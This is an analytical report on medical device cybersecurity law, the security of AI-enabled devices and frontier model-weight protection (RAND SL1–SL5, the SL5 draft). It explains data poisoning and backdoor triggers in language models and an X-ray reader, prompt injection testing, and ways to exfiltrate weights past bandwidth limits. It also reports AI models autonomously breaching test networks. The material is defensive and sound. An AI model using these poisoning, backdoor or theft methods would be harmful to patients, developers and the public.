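Security officials call a device "legacy" if it is still in use but cannot reasonably be protected against current threats. The English MRI scanners that ran Windows XP during the WannaCry attack are an example. Section 524B applies to such a device only when its manufacturer makes a change that needs the FDA's permission.

Morgan Lewis notes that the law has no exception for legacy devices at that point, and that the FDA did not offer one in its 2025 guidance. A manufacturer may therefore have to redesign an old product before improving it. If it cannot afford the redesign, it has a reason to drop the improvement and keep selling the old version. Exempting old devices would remove that incentive, but it would also let manufacturers keep updating insecure products indefinitely without fixing their security.

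Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, has proposed reaching back to older devices, though only some of them. In a letter of May 26, 2026, Cotton (2026) asked the FDA and CISA to review Chinese-made devices cleared before March 29, 2023, citing the Contec monitor, which the FDA had made the subject of a Class II recall in May 2025. The following month Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Countering Chinese Cyberthreats for Patients Act*. The bill would have the FDA do the following:

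- Review every internet-capable device that a Chinese-owned or Chinese-based manufacturer had cleared or approved by March 28, 2023.
- Ask each manufacturer, within 180 days of the law's enactment, for a software bill of materials, design documents and the locations of servers that hold patient data.
- Order companies to stop distributing any device that the review finds to be a cybersecurity risk, and tell hospitals to stop using it, within 18 months of enactment.
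- Issue the same order if a manufacturer does not supply the information within 180 days of the request.

The last of these would address the problem CISA had in 2022, when Contec did not reply and CISA could do little more than say so. The bill would also let the FDA exempt a device if removing it would cause a shortage dangerous to patients. That concession is sensible because a hospital may be better off with an insecure monitor than with none.

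The bill's weakness is that it selects devices by the manufacturer's nationality. St. Jude's pacemakers, Hospira's pumps, BD's pumps and Illumina's sequencers all had flaws, but the bill would not review any of them because their makers are American. Supporters can justify a special rule for Chinese devices by arguing that a hostile government might force a company under its control to misuse a device, which is a separate danger from careless design. But that doesn't justify exempting other insecure old devices from review.

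### Measuring the effect of the device rules

Injury counts are a poor measure of what the rules have achieved. The FDA knew of no patient harmed through the flaws in the pacemakers, the Illumina sequencers or the Contec monitors, so there is no baseline of known injuries against which to measure Section 524B. Attacks on devices may be rare, or hospitals may fail to recognize them. An intruder who altered a genetic result, for example, might leave no sign that it was wrong.

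Recalls are ambiguous evidence too. The Illumina and Contec recalls came after Section 524B took effect but concerned products designed before it. More recalls could mean that devices were getting worse, researchers were looking harder, or manufacturers had become more willing to admit flaws. Illumina, for example, added a recall to the count by reporting its own flaw to CISA.

Surveys of hospital equipment have a different problem, which is that hospitals replace devices slowly. Suppose a hospital has 3,850 connected devices, the reported figure for a typical US hospital, and replaces each one after 15 years at an even rate. It would replace about 257 a year, or roughly 950 between the law taking effect and December 2026, which is a quarter of the total. Some of the replacements would be models that the FDA cleared before the law and that manufacturers still sell unchanged. If half were,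 only about 12% of the hospital's devices would have gone through the new review. A count of devices with known flaws would therefore mostly reflect decisions that manufacturers made years before 2023. Under the same assumptions, the last device bought before the law would stay in use until 2038.

A fairer test would compare similar devices from the same manufacturers, some cleared shortly before March 29, 2023, and some shortly after October 1 of that year, when the FDA's grace period ended. Independent testers could attack the devices without knowing when each was cleared, then record how many serious flaws they found and how long the manufacturers took to fix them. This comparison would underestimate the law's effect if manufacturers had improved their products early because they expected the law, and overestimate it if hospitals had been demanding better security anyway.

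Figures from the FDA's own reviews would measure the review process more directly than the security of devices. If the agency asked fewer manufacturers for missing security information, that would suggest they had learned what to file, but a complete file can still describe a poorly secured device. Shorter reviews could reflect better submissions or less thorough checking. A change in the number of reviewers could also affect both the number of requests and the length of reviews, even if the devices stayed the same.

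## Medical devices that contain AI

Medical devices have contained AI models since the 1990s, so the device rules already apply to some of these models. The FDA's database of AI-enabled devices had 1,357 entries on September 30, 2025, 1,039 of them for radiology (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*). Most AI-enabled devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an older one (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*).

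The FDA regulates the finished device, not the model inside it. For example, a program might check chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and alert a radiologist when it finds one. If the program can connect to the internet, its manufacturer must give the FDA everything a pump manufacturer must, including a plan for handling security flaws and a list of its software components.

### Seven threats to a model

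In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, including seven AI risks that manufacturers of cyber devices should address in their submissions. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists the risks, and the table applies them to the X-ray reader.

| Threat | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|
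| Data poisoning | Slip mislabeled X-rays into the training images so that the model learns to miss collapsed lungs |
| Model inversion and theft | Send the model many images and use its answers to infer private details or build a copy |
| Model evasion | Alter an X-ray too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misreads it |
| Data leakage | Extract patients' data from the system |
| Overfitting | Tie the model so closely to its training images that it fails on slightly different ones |
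| Model bias | Skew the training images so that the model works badly for some patients |
| Performance drift | Change the data the model receives so that its accuracy declines |

Overfitting, bias and drift also happen without an attacker. For example, a model may become less accurate because a hospital buys a new scanner. A manufacturer that sees accuracy fall can't tell immediately whether the cause is a security problem or an ordinary quality problem, whereas a forged command to a pump is almost certainly a security problem.

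Model theft is on the FDA's list, but it would rarely count as an uncontrolled risk because a stolen copy doesn't harm patients by itself. It could harm them indirectly, since some attackers study a model to prepare a further attack, as Chase and colleagues point out. A thief could privately test altered images on a copy of the X-ray reader's model until one fooled it.

A manufacturer that installs the model in every hospital gives thieves many places to steal it from. It could keep the model on its own cloud servers instead, but hospitals would then lose access to it whenever the servers failed. Chase and colleagues cite a ransomware attack on Elekta's cloud services that affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities.

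The guidance was still a draft on October 1, 2026, when the FDA made finalizing it a top priority for the new fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Manufacturers are bound by the duties in Section 524B regardless, and the draft only indicates how the FDA thinks those duties apply to an AI model.

### Updates approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily be such a change. To avoid a new review each time, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan exactly.

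The FDA described the idea in a 2019 discussion paper and authorized the first plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress expressly gave it the authority to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA later issued final guidance on plans for AI devices (FDA, 2024). A plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their risks and benefits.

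Suppose the plan for the X-ray reader allows the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. Under the plan, the new model must find at least 90% of collapsed lungs and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of other X-rays. The manufacturer tests the retrained model on 1,000 X-rays, 400 of which show a collapsed lung. The model finds 376 of those (94%) and raises 54 false alarms on the other 600 (9%), so the manufacturer can release it. If the model had found only 352 (88%), the manufacturer could not have released it under the plan. The manufacturer would need a new submission to add pneumonia detection, however well the model performed, because the plan does not cover pneumonia.

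A competitor that uses the reader as a predicate must compare its product with the version from before the planned changes. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, an updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared that version. Without this rule, competitors could compare new devices with a model that no reviewer had seen.

These plans matter for security because retraining may be the only way to fix a weakness in a model. A routine patch to ordinary software usually doesn't change the device's diagnoses or require advance notice to the FDA, but retraining a model to resist altered images could also change its answers on normal images. A manufacturer without a suitable plan might have to wait for the FDA's permission before fixing the weakness. But a plan covers changes the manufacturer foresees, so it may not cover the fix when attackers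 find a weakness the manufacturer did not expect.

A plan can also help an attacker. Suppose someone poisons the new scanner images so that the retrained model ignores a collapsed lung whenever a small mark appears in the corner of the X-ray. None of the 1,000 test images has the mark, so the model passes with the same scores and goes to every hospital without another review. Because the test cannot catch the problem, the manufacturer would have to control where its training images came from.

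### Fixes that nobody can fully confirm

Chase and colleagues at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, interviewed manufacturers, hospitals, consultants and security companies. They found that manufacturers worried about how unpredictable AI can be and were very careful about using it in roles that directly involve treatment. Large language models, which produce text, were not yet common in devices.

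Their analysis distinguishes "locked" models from "adaptive" ones. A locked model stops learning after development, so the manufacturer can give it a version number and test it against a fixed set of cases. An adaptive model keeps learning while hospitals use it. It can improve faster, but the manufacturer may skip the checks that would reveal an attack, and attackers can keep trying to feed it poisoned data. The device rules fit locked models much better, because a reviewer can't clear a particular version of a model that keeps changing.

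Even a locked model can be hard to repair. When ordinary software fails, engineers can usually repeat the failure, trace it step by step to its cause and check that the patch works. Chase and colleagues argue that engineers cannot trace most AI decisions this way, and that some models give different answers to the same input. Nobody can then be completely confident that a fix always works.

The uncertainty affects how much testing a fix needs. Suppose a prompt injection still succeeds once in 100 attempts after the manufacturer's fix. If the attempts are independent, a tester who makes 50 has about a 60% chance of seeing no success and wrongly concluding that the fix is complete. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success would take about 300 attempts. The pump in the dose-command example needs far fewer tests because it makes the same calculation every time.

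Chase and colleagues recommend securing the training data, keeping test data separate from it, and adding "guardrails" to detect suspicious inputs or behavior. They warn that guardrails can't guarantee control, so they also recommend giving an AI component no more access to other systems than it needs, which limits the damage when a guardrail fails. They conclude that manufacturers can manage AI by gradually extending existing practices such as threat modeling and SBOMs. This is convincing for threat modeling, since an engineer can add poisoned data to a list of threats as easily as a forged command, but less convincing for patching, because they themselves explain why a fix may not hold.

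### The FDA's questions about generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, makes these problems more severe. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA deliberately left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

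Few if any generative devices have reached the market. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorized one, although in March 2026 the FDA gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, counts an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025 as a generative device. The product converses with patients through a language model but follows a fixed protocol underneath, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as generative.

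The FDA would judge a product's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy would be low risk, while advising a patient on changing an insulin dose would be high risk. Riskier products would need more evidence. The FDA would test them much as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors, with standardized exams and then observation in realistic settings, because nobody can test every question a patient might ask.

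One of the ten areas the FDA proposes for the examinations is security. Testers would use prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations to try to push the product beyond its intended use. They would also count refusing reasonable requests as a failure, so a manufacturer could not pass by making the product useless. The Contec monitor's patch nearly made that device useless by removing its network connection.

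The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favors this trade, arguing that a study before sale captures one version of a model at one moment, while monitoring catches problems nobody could have predicted. It also has a commercial interest, since lighter requirements before sale would help its clients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has offered similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them. Lenz adds that current quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes a design, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change.

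Monitoring through regular testing will show a fall in accuracy from 94% to 85% over six months, but an attack that makes the reader miss one chosen patient's collapsed lung would hardly affect the average. The case for the trade is therefore stronger for gradual decline than for deliberate attacks.

### When another company changes the model

Many manufacturers build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company has trained. If that company hosts the model, its updates can change a medical device that the FDA has already cleared, and the device manufacturer may not know. Regulators wrote earlier rules on the assumption that the manufacturer decided when its product changed.

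The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such updates and respond to them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible responses, from recording a change in the manufacturer's own files to seeking the FDA's authorization before making it. A manufacturer could also negotiate a contract that requires notice of updates, or run its tests every night, as Innolitics suggested to the FDA in 2024. The best protection is probably a contract that fixes the version of the model. But the foundation model's developer will eventually stop supporting that version, and the device will then depend on unsupported software, like a hospital scanner that runs Windows XP.

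Manufacturers also know little about the models they buy. Foundation models influence which requests a device refuses and how it presents its answers, but their developers may keep the details secret, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary "master file" of confidential information, which the model's developer would send directly to the FDA and device manufacturers could refer to in their submissions with the developer's permission. Innolitics lists the proposed contents, which include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, its guardrails and any promise to announce updates.

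A master file would help the FDA's reviewers more than anyone else. The device manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported. It might have to do so without reading the file, and hospitals would not see the file at all. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer that earns most of its income outside medicine has little reason to prepare a master file, unless manufacturers choose models partly on whether one exists.

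### What the comments said

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS's *GenAI* reviewed the responses. Much of the argument is about who should bear the burden.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them, with worked examples, because otherwise two manufacturers could rate similar products differently. It fears that a sharp boundary between categories would lead companies to design around it instead of reducing the risk. It also opposes automatically treating products for patients as riskier, and prefers tests of specific tasks to broad judgments of competence.

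*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. Device manufacturers have resisted such broad duties. In response to an earlier FDA request, the trade group AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules were enough and that new monitoring requirements could harm safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported.

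The providers have the stronger case on changes to the underlying model, because a hospital cannot detect such changes. But only the hospital learns whether a patient whose X-ray the device classified as normal turned out to have a collapsed lung. A manufacturer can hardly monitor accuracy unless hospitals send it such results.

### What the software list leaves out

The SBOM requirement in Section 524B does not mention weights or training data. If the manufacturer of the X-ray reader downloaded another company's foundation model and trained it further on 200,000 chest X-rays, an ordinary SBOM would document the surrounding software well but give little useful information about the model.

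| Part of the X-ray reader | In an ordinary SBOM? | Can a hospital look up known flaws? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Yes | Yes |
| Library that opens image files | Yes | Yes |
| Software that runs the model | Yes | Yes |
| Foundation model's weights | Perhaps, as one unexplained file | Rarely |
| Data used to train the foundation model | No | No |
| The 200,000 chest X-rays | No | No |
| Written instructions given to the model | No | No |

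The first three rows are still useful. Chase and colleagues stress that AI products consist mostly of ordinary software and share its flaws. An intruder who exploits a bug in the image library could change the reader's diagnoses without touching the model.

Chase and colleagues observe that the prompts given to a language model effectively act as code. A manufacturer can change a device's behavior by editing a sentence of the prompt, but a tool that generates a software bill of materials (SBOM) looks for software packages and would not detect the change.

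An AI bill of materials extends a software bill of materials (SBOM) to cover the model, its training data and the models it was derived from. Manufacturers can write one in either of the usual SBOM formats. CycloneDX added support for machine learning models in 2023, and SPDX added sections for models and datasets in 2024.

| Subject | Examples of CycloneDX fields | Examples of SPDX fields |
|---|---|---|
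| The model | Task, architecture, inputs and outputs | Type of model, training settings |
| Its origin | The earlier models it came from | Links to the datasets used to train and test it |
| Its data | Datasets used | Size, method of collection, known biases |
| Its performance | Results of tests | Results of tests and the thresholds for decisions |
| Its limits | Technical limitations, intended uses | Limitations, safety risk assessment |

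For the X-ray reader, the record would name the foundation model and its version, link it to the retrained version, and describe the 200,000 X-rays. But most of these fields are optional, and the manufacturer can describe the foundation model only from what its developer has disclosed.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani et al., 2024) studied 32,111 model cards, which are descriptions that developers publish with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. However, a developer can fill in the training section without naming every data source. The FDA noted in a 2024 briefing paper that developers typically cannot know everything in a very large training set.

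### Looking up a poisoned model

A hospital can use an SBOM because someone else has already linked software version numbers to known flaws. It can identify a weights file even more precisely than a piece of software, by using the file's hash to check that it is exactly the one the developer released. But the hospital can't use the hash to find out whether the developer trained the model on poisoned data.

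In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the words and word fragments in a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the standard medical tests. Examinations like those the FDA proposes could miss this kind of damage unless testers looked for it specifically. Checking each answer against a database of medical knowledge worked better, catching 91.9% of the harmful content.

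Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that larger models were no harder to poison. They planted documents in the training data that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Gibberish is easy to spot, and the experiment does not establish that a subtle false diagnosis would be as easy to plant.

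For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. If an AI bill of materials accounted for 99.99% of that data, the missing 0.01% would still be about 60 times as large as the poisoned portion. An SBOM that lists 99% of a device's components is very useful, because the hospital can check each one listed. But a nearly complete list of training data can omit the poisoned documents, or include them under the name of a trustworthy source that an attacker has altered.

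An AI bill of materials becomes much more useful once somebody has discovered poisoned training data. If researchers announced that an attacker had tampered with a public collection of chest X-rays, a hospital could search its AI bills of materials for that collection and find the devices trained on it. It could also find devices built on a model that someone else had trained on the collection, just as a search for IPnet found pumps whose manufacturers had never chosen IPnet. As with IPnet, a match would not prove that the device was dangerous, because the model might not have learned the harmful behavior.

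The manufacturer could not fix an affected reader by patching its code, since no single line would contain the fault. It would have to retrain the model without the tampered images or build the reader on a different model, then repeat its tests and possibly obtain new permission from the FDA. In the meantime, the hospital could turn the reader off and have its radiologists check every X-ray.

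## Security levels for model weights

The FDA lists model theft among the threats to AI-enabled devices, but it has no scale for rating how well a company protects a model from theft. RAND published such a scale in 2024, based on interviews with 32 experts about who might steal model weights, how they would do it and what would stop them. The experts included 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. AI companies, standards writers and critics now use RAND's levels, SL1 to SL5, to describe how secure a model is.

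### Five classes of attacker

RAND ranks attackers by the skill, money and people behind an operation. It defines each security level by the strongest class of attacker that level would probably stop, and each level includes the measures of every level below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
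| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during computation, four layers |
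| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

SL5 is defined more weakly than the others, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet build one.

The defenses at each level are based on a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others include bribery, armed break-ins, compromised suppliers and reading the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. Most had already worked in real attacks on other targets.

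The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND assigned the defense against each vector to the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically use that vector. Eight vectors were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

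Each score applies to a single operation against an ordinary technology company with SL1 security. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. RAND estimated that the leading state groups could mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year.

Strong protection against one attack vector does not make up for weak protection against another, because an attacker who finds a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server can ignore the well-guarded one. RAND's examples include the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

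Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens. RAND described its lists of measures as information for security teams, not as a compliance standard. A regulator that adopted them could check whether a company had taken the SL4 measures, but would still be relying on contested judgment about whether those measures stop a state.

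### The SL5 standard

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from AI companies, published a first draft of requirements for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to ten families of security controls in a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

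| Control family | Example of what the draft asks for |
|---|---|
| Access control | Two people approve sensitive operations on the weights |
| Configuration management | Only approved software runs beside the weights |
| Identification and authentication | AI chips prove their identity before exchanging data |
| Physical and environmental protection | Entrances with two interlocking doors |
| Program management | A program to detect disloyal or compromised staff |
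| Personnel security | Deeper vetting for people with more access |
| System and services acquisition | Software testing suited to attacks by states |
| Supply chain risk management | Inspection of hardware for tampering |
| System and communications protection | A physical limit on data leaving the weights' network |
| System and information integrity | Chips refuse code without a valid digital signature |

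The SL5 network has no connection to the internet. It contains smaller "weight enclaves", which hold the protected models and the few systems that must read the weights directly, such as those that train and run the models. Nobody may write and run code interactively in an enclave, and programmers must test and sign their code before it runs there. Riskier work, such as experiments designed by an AI model, takes place in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 network, so a faulty or malicious experiment does not run next to the weights.

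Each enclave occupies a single building. Large data transfers between enclaves must use encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The draft suggests that sites might exchange training updates by courier once a day, but calls the idea speculative.

The Task Force started with the requirements that take longest to meet. Rooms that hold protected systems need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals and usually no windows, which are hard to add to a finished data center. Chips are also slow to change. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the computer's main processor and does not protect against physical attacks. Fixing this takes chip designers years, so buyers have to ask for it while the next generation is being designed. Unlike a pump manufacturer, which can patch software after sale, an AI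 company with an inadequate building may have to build another.

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It leaves several problems open:

- Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without the government's help.
- Nobody can reliably detect training data or documents that an attacker has doctored to subvert a model.
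- The company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the draft's writers ask whether such a certificate means much.

The last of these matters most for a comparison with medical devices, since the FDA's reviewers do not work for the manufacturer.

A NIST workshop agenda (2026) put the SL5 overlay in the same session as a RAND standard for SL3 and a federal framework for AI data centers. NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), examines threats and gaps in protection. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data center security standards for AI* notes that, outside classified sites, existing standards rarely require enough protection against leaked signals.

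### Threat modeling a weights store

An engineer can apply the FDA's threat modeling exercise to stored model weights much as they would to an infusion pump. For example, a developer might keep a one-terabyte model in its data center and offer it to the public.

1. The engineer maps every place where the weights exist or could be read, including training systems, researchers' tools, backups and any copy that a customer runs on its own premises.
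2. The engineer states assumptions about the attacker. The pump's manufacturer assumes a hostile hospital network. The developer assumes that an intruder is already on its office network and, from SL3 upward, that the thief may be an employee.
3. The engineer traces an attack from start to finish and assigns a defense to each step.
4. Testers try to get the weights out, or a harmless dummy file of the same size.
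5. The developer decides whether it can accept the risk that remains.

| Thief's action | Defense | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over an engineer's laptop | No weights on laptops, and a physical key for each login | The thief acts as the engineer while the engineer is logged in |
| Requests the weights | An interface that runs the model without releasing the file, and a second person's approval | Two insiders cooperate, or the second person approves without looking |
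| Reads the weights during computation | Chips that decrypt the weights only internally | A flaw in the chip, or a physical attack on it |
| Sends the file out over the network | A hardware limit on outgoing data | A slow theft that nobody notices |
| Carries out a drive | Guards, searches and the two-person rule | Collusion among staff |

The method carries over well from pumps to model weights. In both cases, engineers distrust the network, require a second human action for dangerous operations and link each threat to a test. The AI developer has an advantage because it controls its building, whereas the pump's manufacturer can't control who is in the hospital.

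Infusion pumps and model weights need different defenses because their attackers have different goals. Someone attacking a pump has to change a command, so a message authentication code can expose the forgery. A thief only has to read the weights, which leaves the original file unchanged, so the same check would not reveal the theft. The two systems should also respond to trouble in opposite ways. A pump that loses contact with its server keeps delivering the drug and sounds an alarm, because stopping could hurt the patient. A weights store that detects a possible theft can cut its connections, although this interrupts service.

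The two cases also differ in how far authorized users can be trusted. In the pump example, a nurse's button press is a safeguard, but an authorized engineer at an AI company is one of the most likely routes to the weights. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk.

The FDA's five grades of patient harm don't help much in deciding how well to protect model weights, because stealing weights doesn't immediately injure anyone. Developers instead base security on what someone could do with a stolen model. The FDA also lets a pump manufacturer transfer some risk to the hospital if it explains what the hospital must do. An AI developer can't transfer the risk of theft this way, because that risk also falls on people who have no contract with the developer and can't protect themselves.

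### Limiting outgoing traffic

The hardware limit on outgoing data is the defense most specific to model weights. It works because weights are large and a model's answers are small. One terabyte is a trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits, so a thief would need the following times to send it:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours |
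| 1 megabit a second | 8 million seconds, or about 93 days |

A thief could finish copying the weights over a weekend at the higher limit. The lower limit would stretch this to three months, even if the thief used the entire connection, which would give security staff time to notice. A thief who used only a tenth of the connection to avoid detection would need about two and a half years. The limit is built into the equipment, so it still works if the thief has defeated all the software on the network.

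A thief could shorten these times by storing each weight less precisely, which could shrink the file to a quarter of its size and cut 93 days to 23, with some loss of quality. If ten enclaves held the same model and each had its own limit, a thief with access to all of them could take a tenth from each and finish in about nine days. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

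The limit is much harder to apply to a public service. If a word takes up about six bytes, 1 megabit a second carries roughly 20,000 words a second, which is more than enough for a research team. A million people each reading five words a second would need 240 megabits a second, and a thief who could use that much capacity could send a terabyte in about nine hours. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the idea, with some calling it extremely useful and others saying it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The SL5 draft avoids the problem by covering only a company's internal use of its models.

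A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Because those answers are legitimate traffic, the limit can slow their collection but cannot distinguish a rival's requests from an ordinary customer's. The SL5 draft therefore covers outputs as well as weights, and suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

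### Protecting ideas

A traffic limit does not protect the ideas behind a model, because they take so little data to send. A 3,000-character page of notes is 24,000 bits, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection can send in about a fortieth of a second.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company that stole two years of a competitor's insights could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power.

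The researchers identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels to match RAND's classes of attacker. Insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so the main defense is compartmentalization, or limiting how much any one person knows or any one system stores. Employees can also accidentally reveal insights in a conference talk or a conversation with friends.

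Two known losses fit this pattern, and neither required the thief to move a large file. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies. In *Security*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Thiergart (2025) described a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

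The first two insight levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The top two could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, and might need government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect securing insights to reduce productivity more than securing weights does, because guarding ideas affects everyone's daily work. A company can choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, for example. But a thief who studies stolen weights may learn some of the techniques that produced them.

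### Where the laboratories stand

AI companies don't publish audited security levels. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, that the most advanced might have some SL4 measures, and that a few were far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the companies at roughly SL3 a year later. Both estimates come from outsiders, though Thiergart's is based on work with the companies.

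An SL3 rating means little unless contractors are also secure, and RAND's SL3 measures include holding suppliers to the company's own security standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model in limited release. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can cut off access.

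Anthropic sets out its plans in more detail than most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include controls against the theft of weights. It says that models able to replace scarce weapons experts, or to automate AI research, would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic recommends this level for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following the recommendation alone. For automated research, it commits to completing "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

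Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate security. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused while its competitors went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic considers some of the old commitments sensible only if other companies match them. This argument has some force for the overall risk from AI. It is weaker for theft, because good security protects a company's own weights whatever its competitors do, though the cost might still cause the company to fall behind.

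Other companies' plans were vaguer, at least in earlier versions. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, also found no concrete security commitments in OpenAI's framework. The criticism of DeepMind concerned version 2.0 of its policy, and the company has since moved to version 3.0, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among twelve developers' policies. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

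By August 2025, four leading companies were relying on security to keep possibly dangerous models away from extremists, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. The essay questions the companies' assurances, partly because some did not claim to be secure against hacker groups. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, an outside assessment of the companies, found that their safety frameworks were more complete than before but had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, clear decision-makers or truly independent audits.

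### Attackers with AI models

A security level describes the attackers a system can stop, so a company can drop a level if attackers improve while its defenses stay the same. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that AI models are quickly improving attackers' tools.

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, or simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported on December 1 that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest network, which had stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

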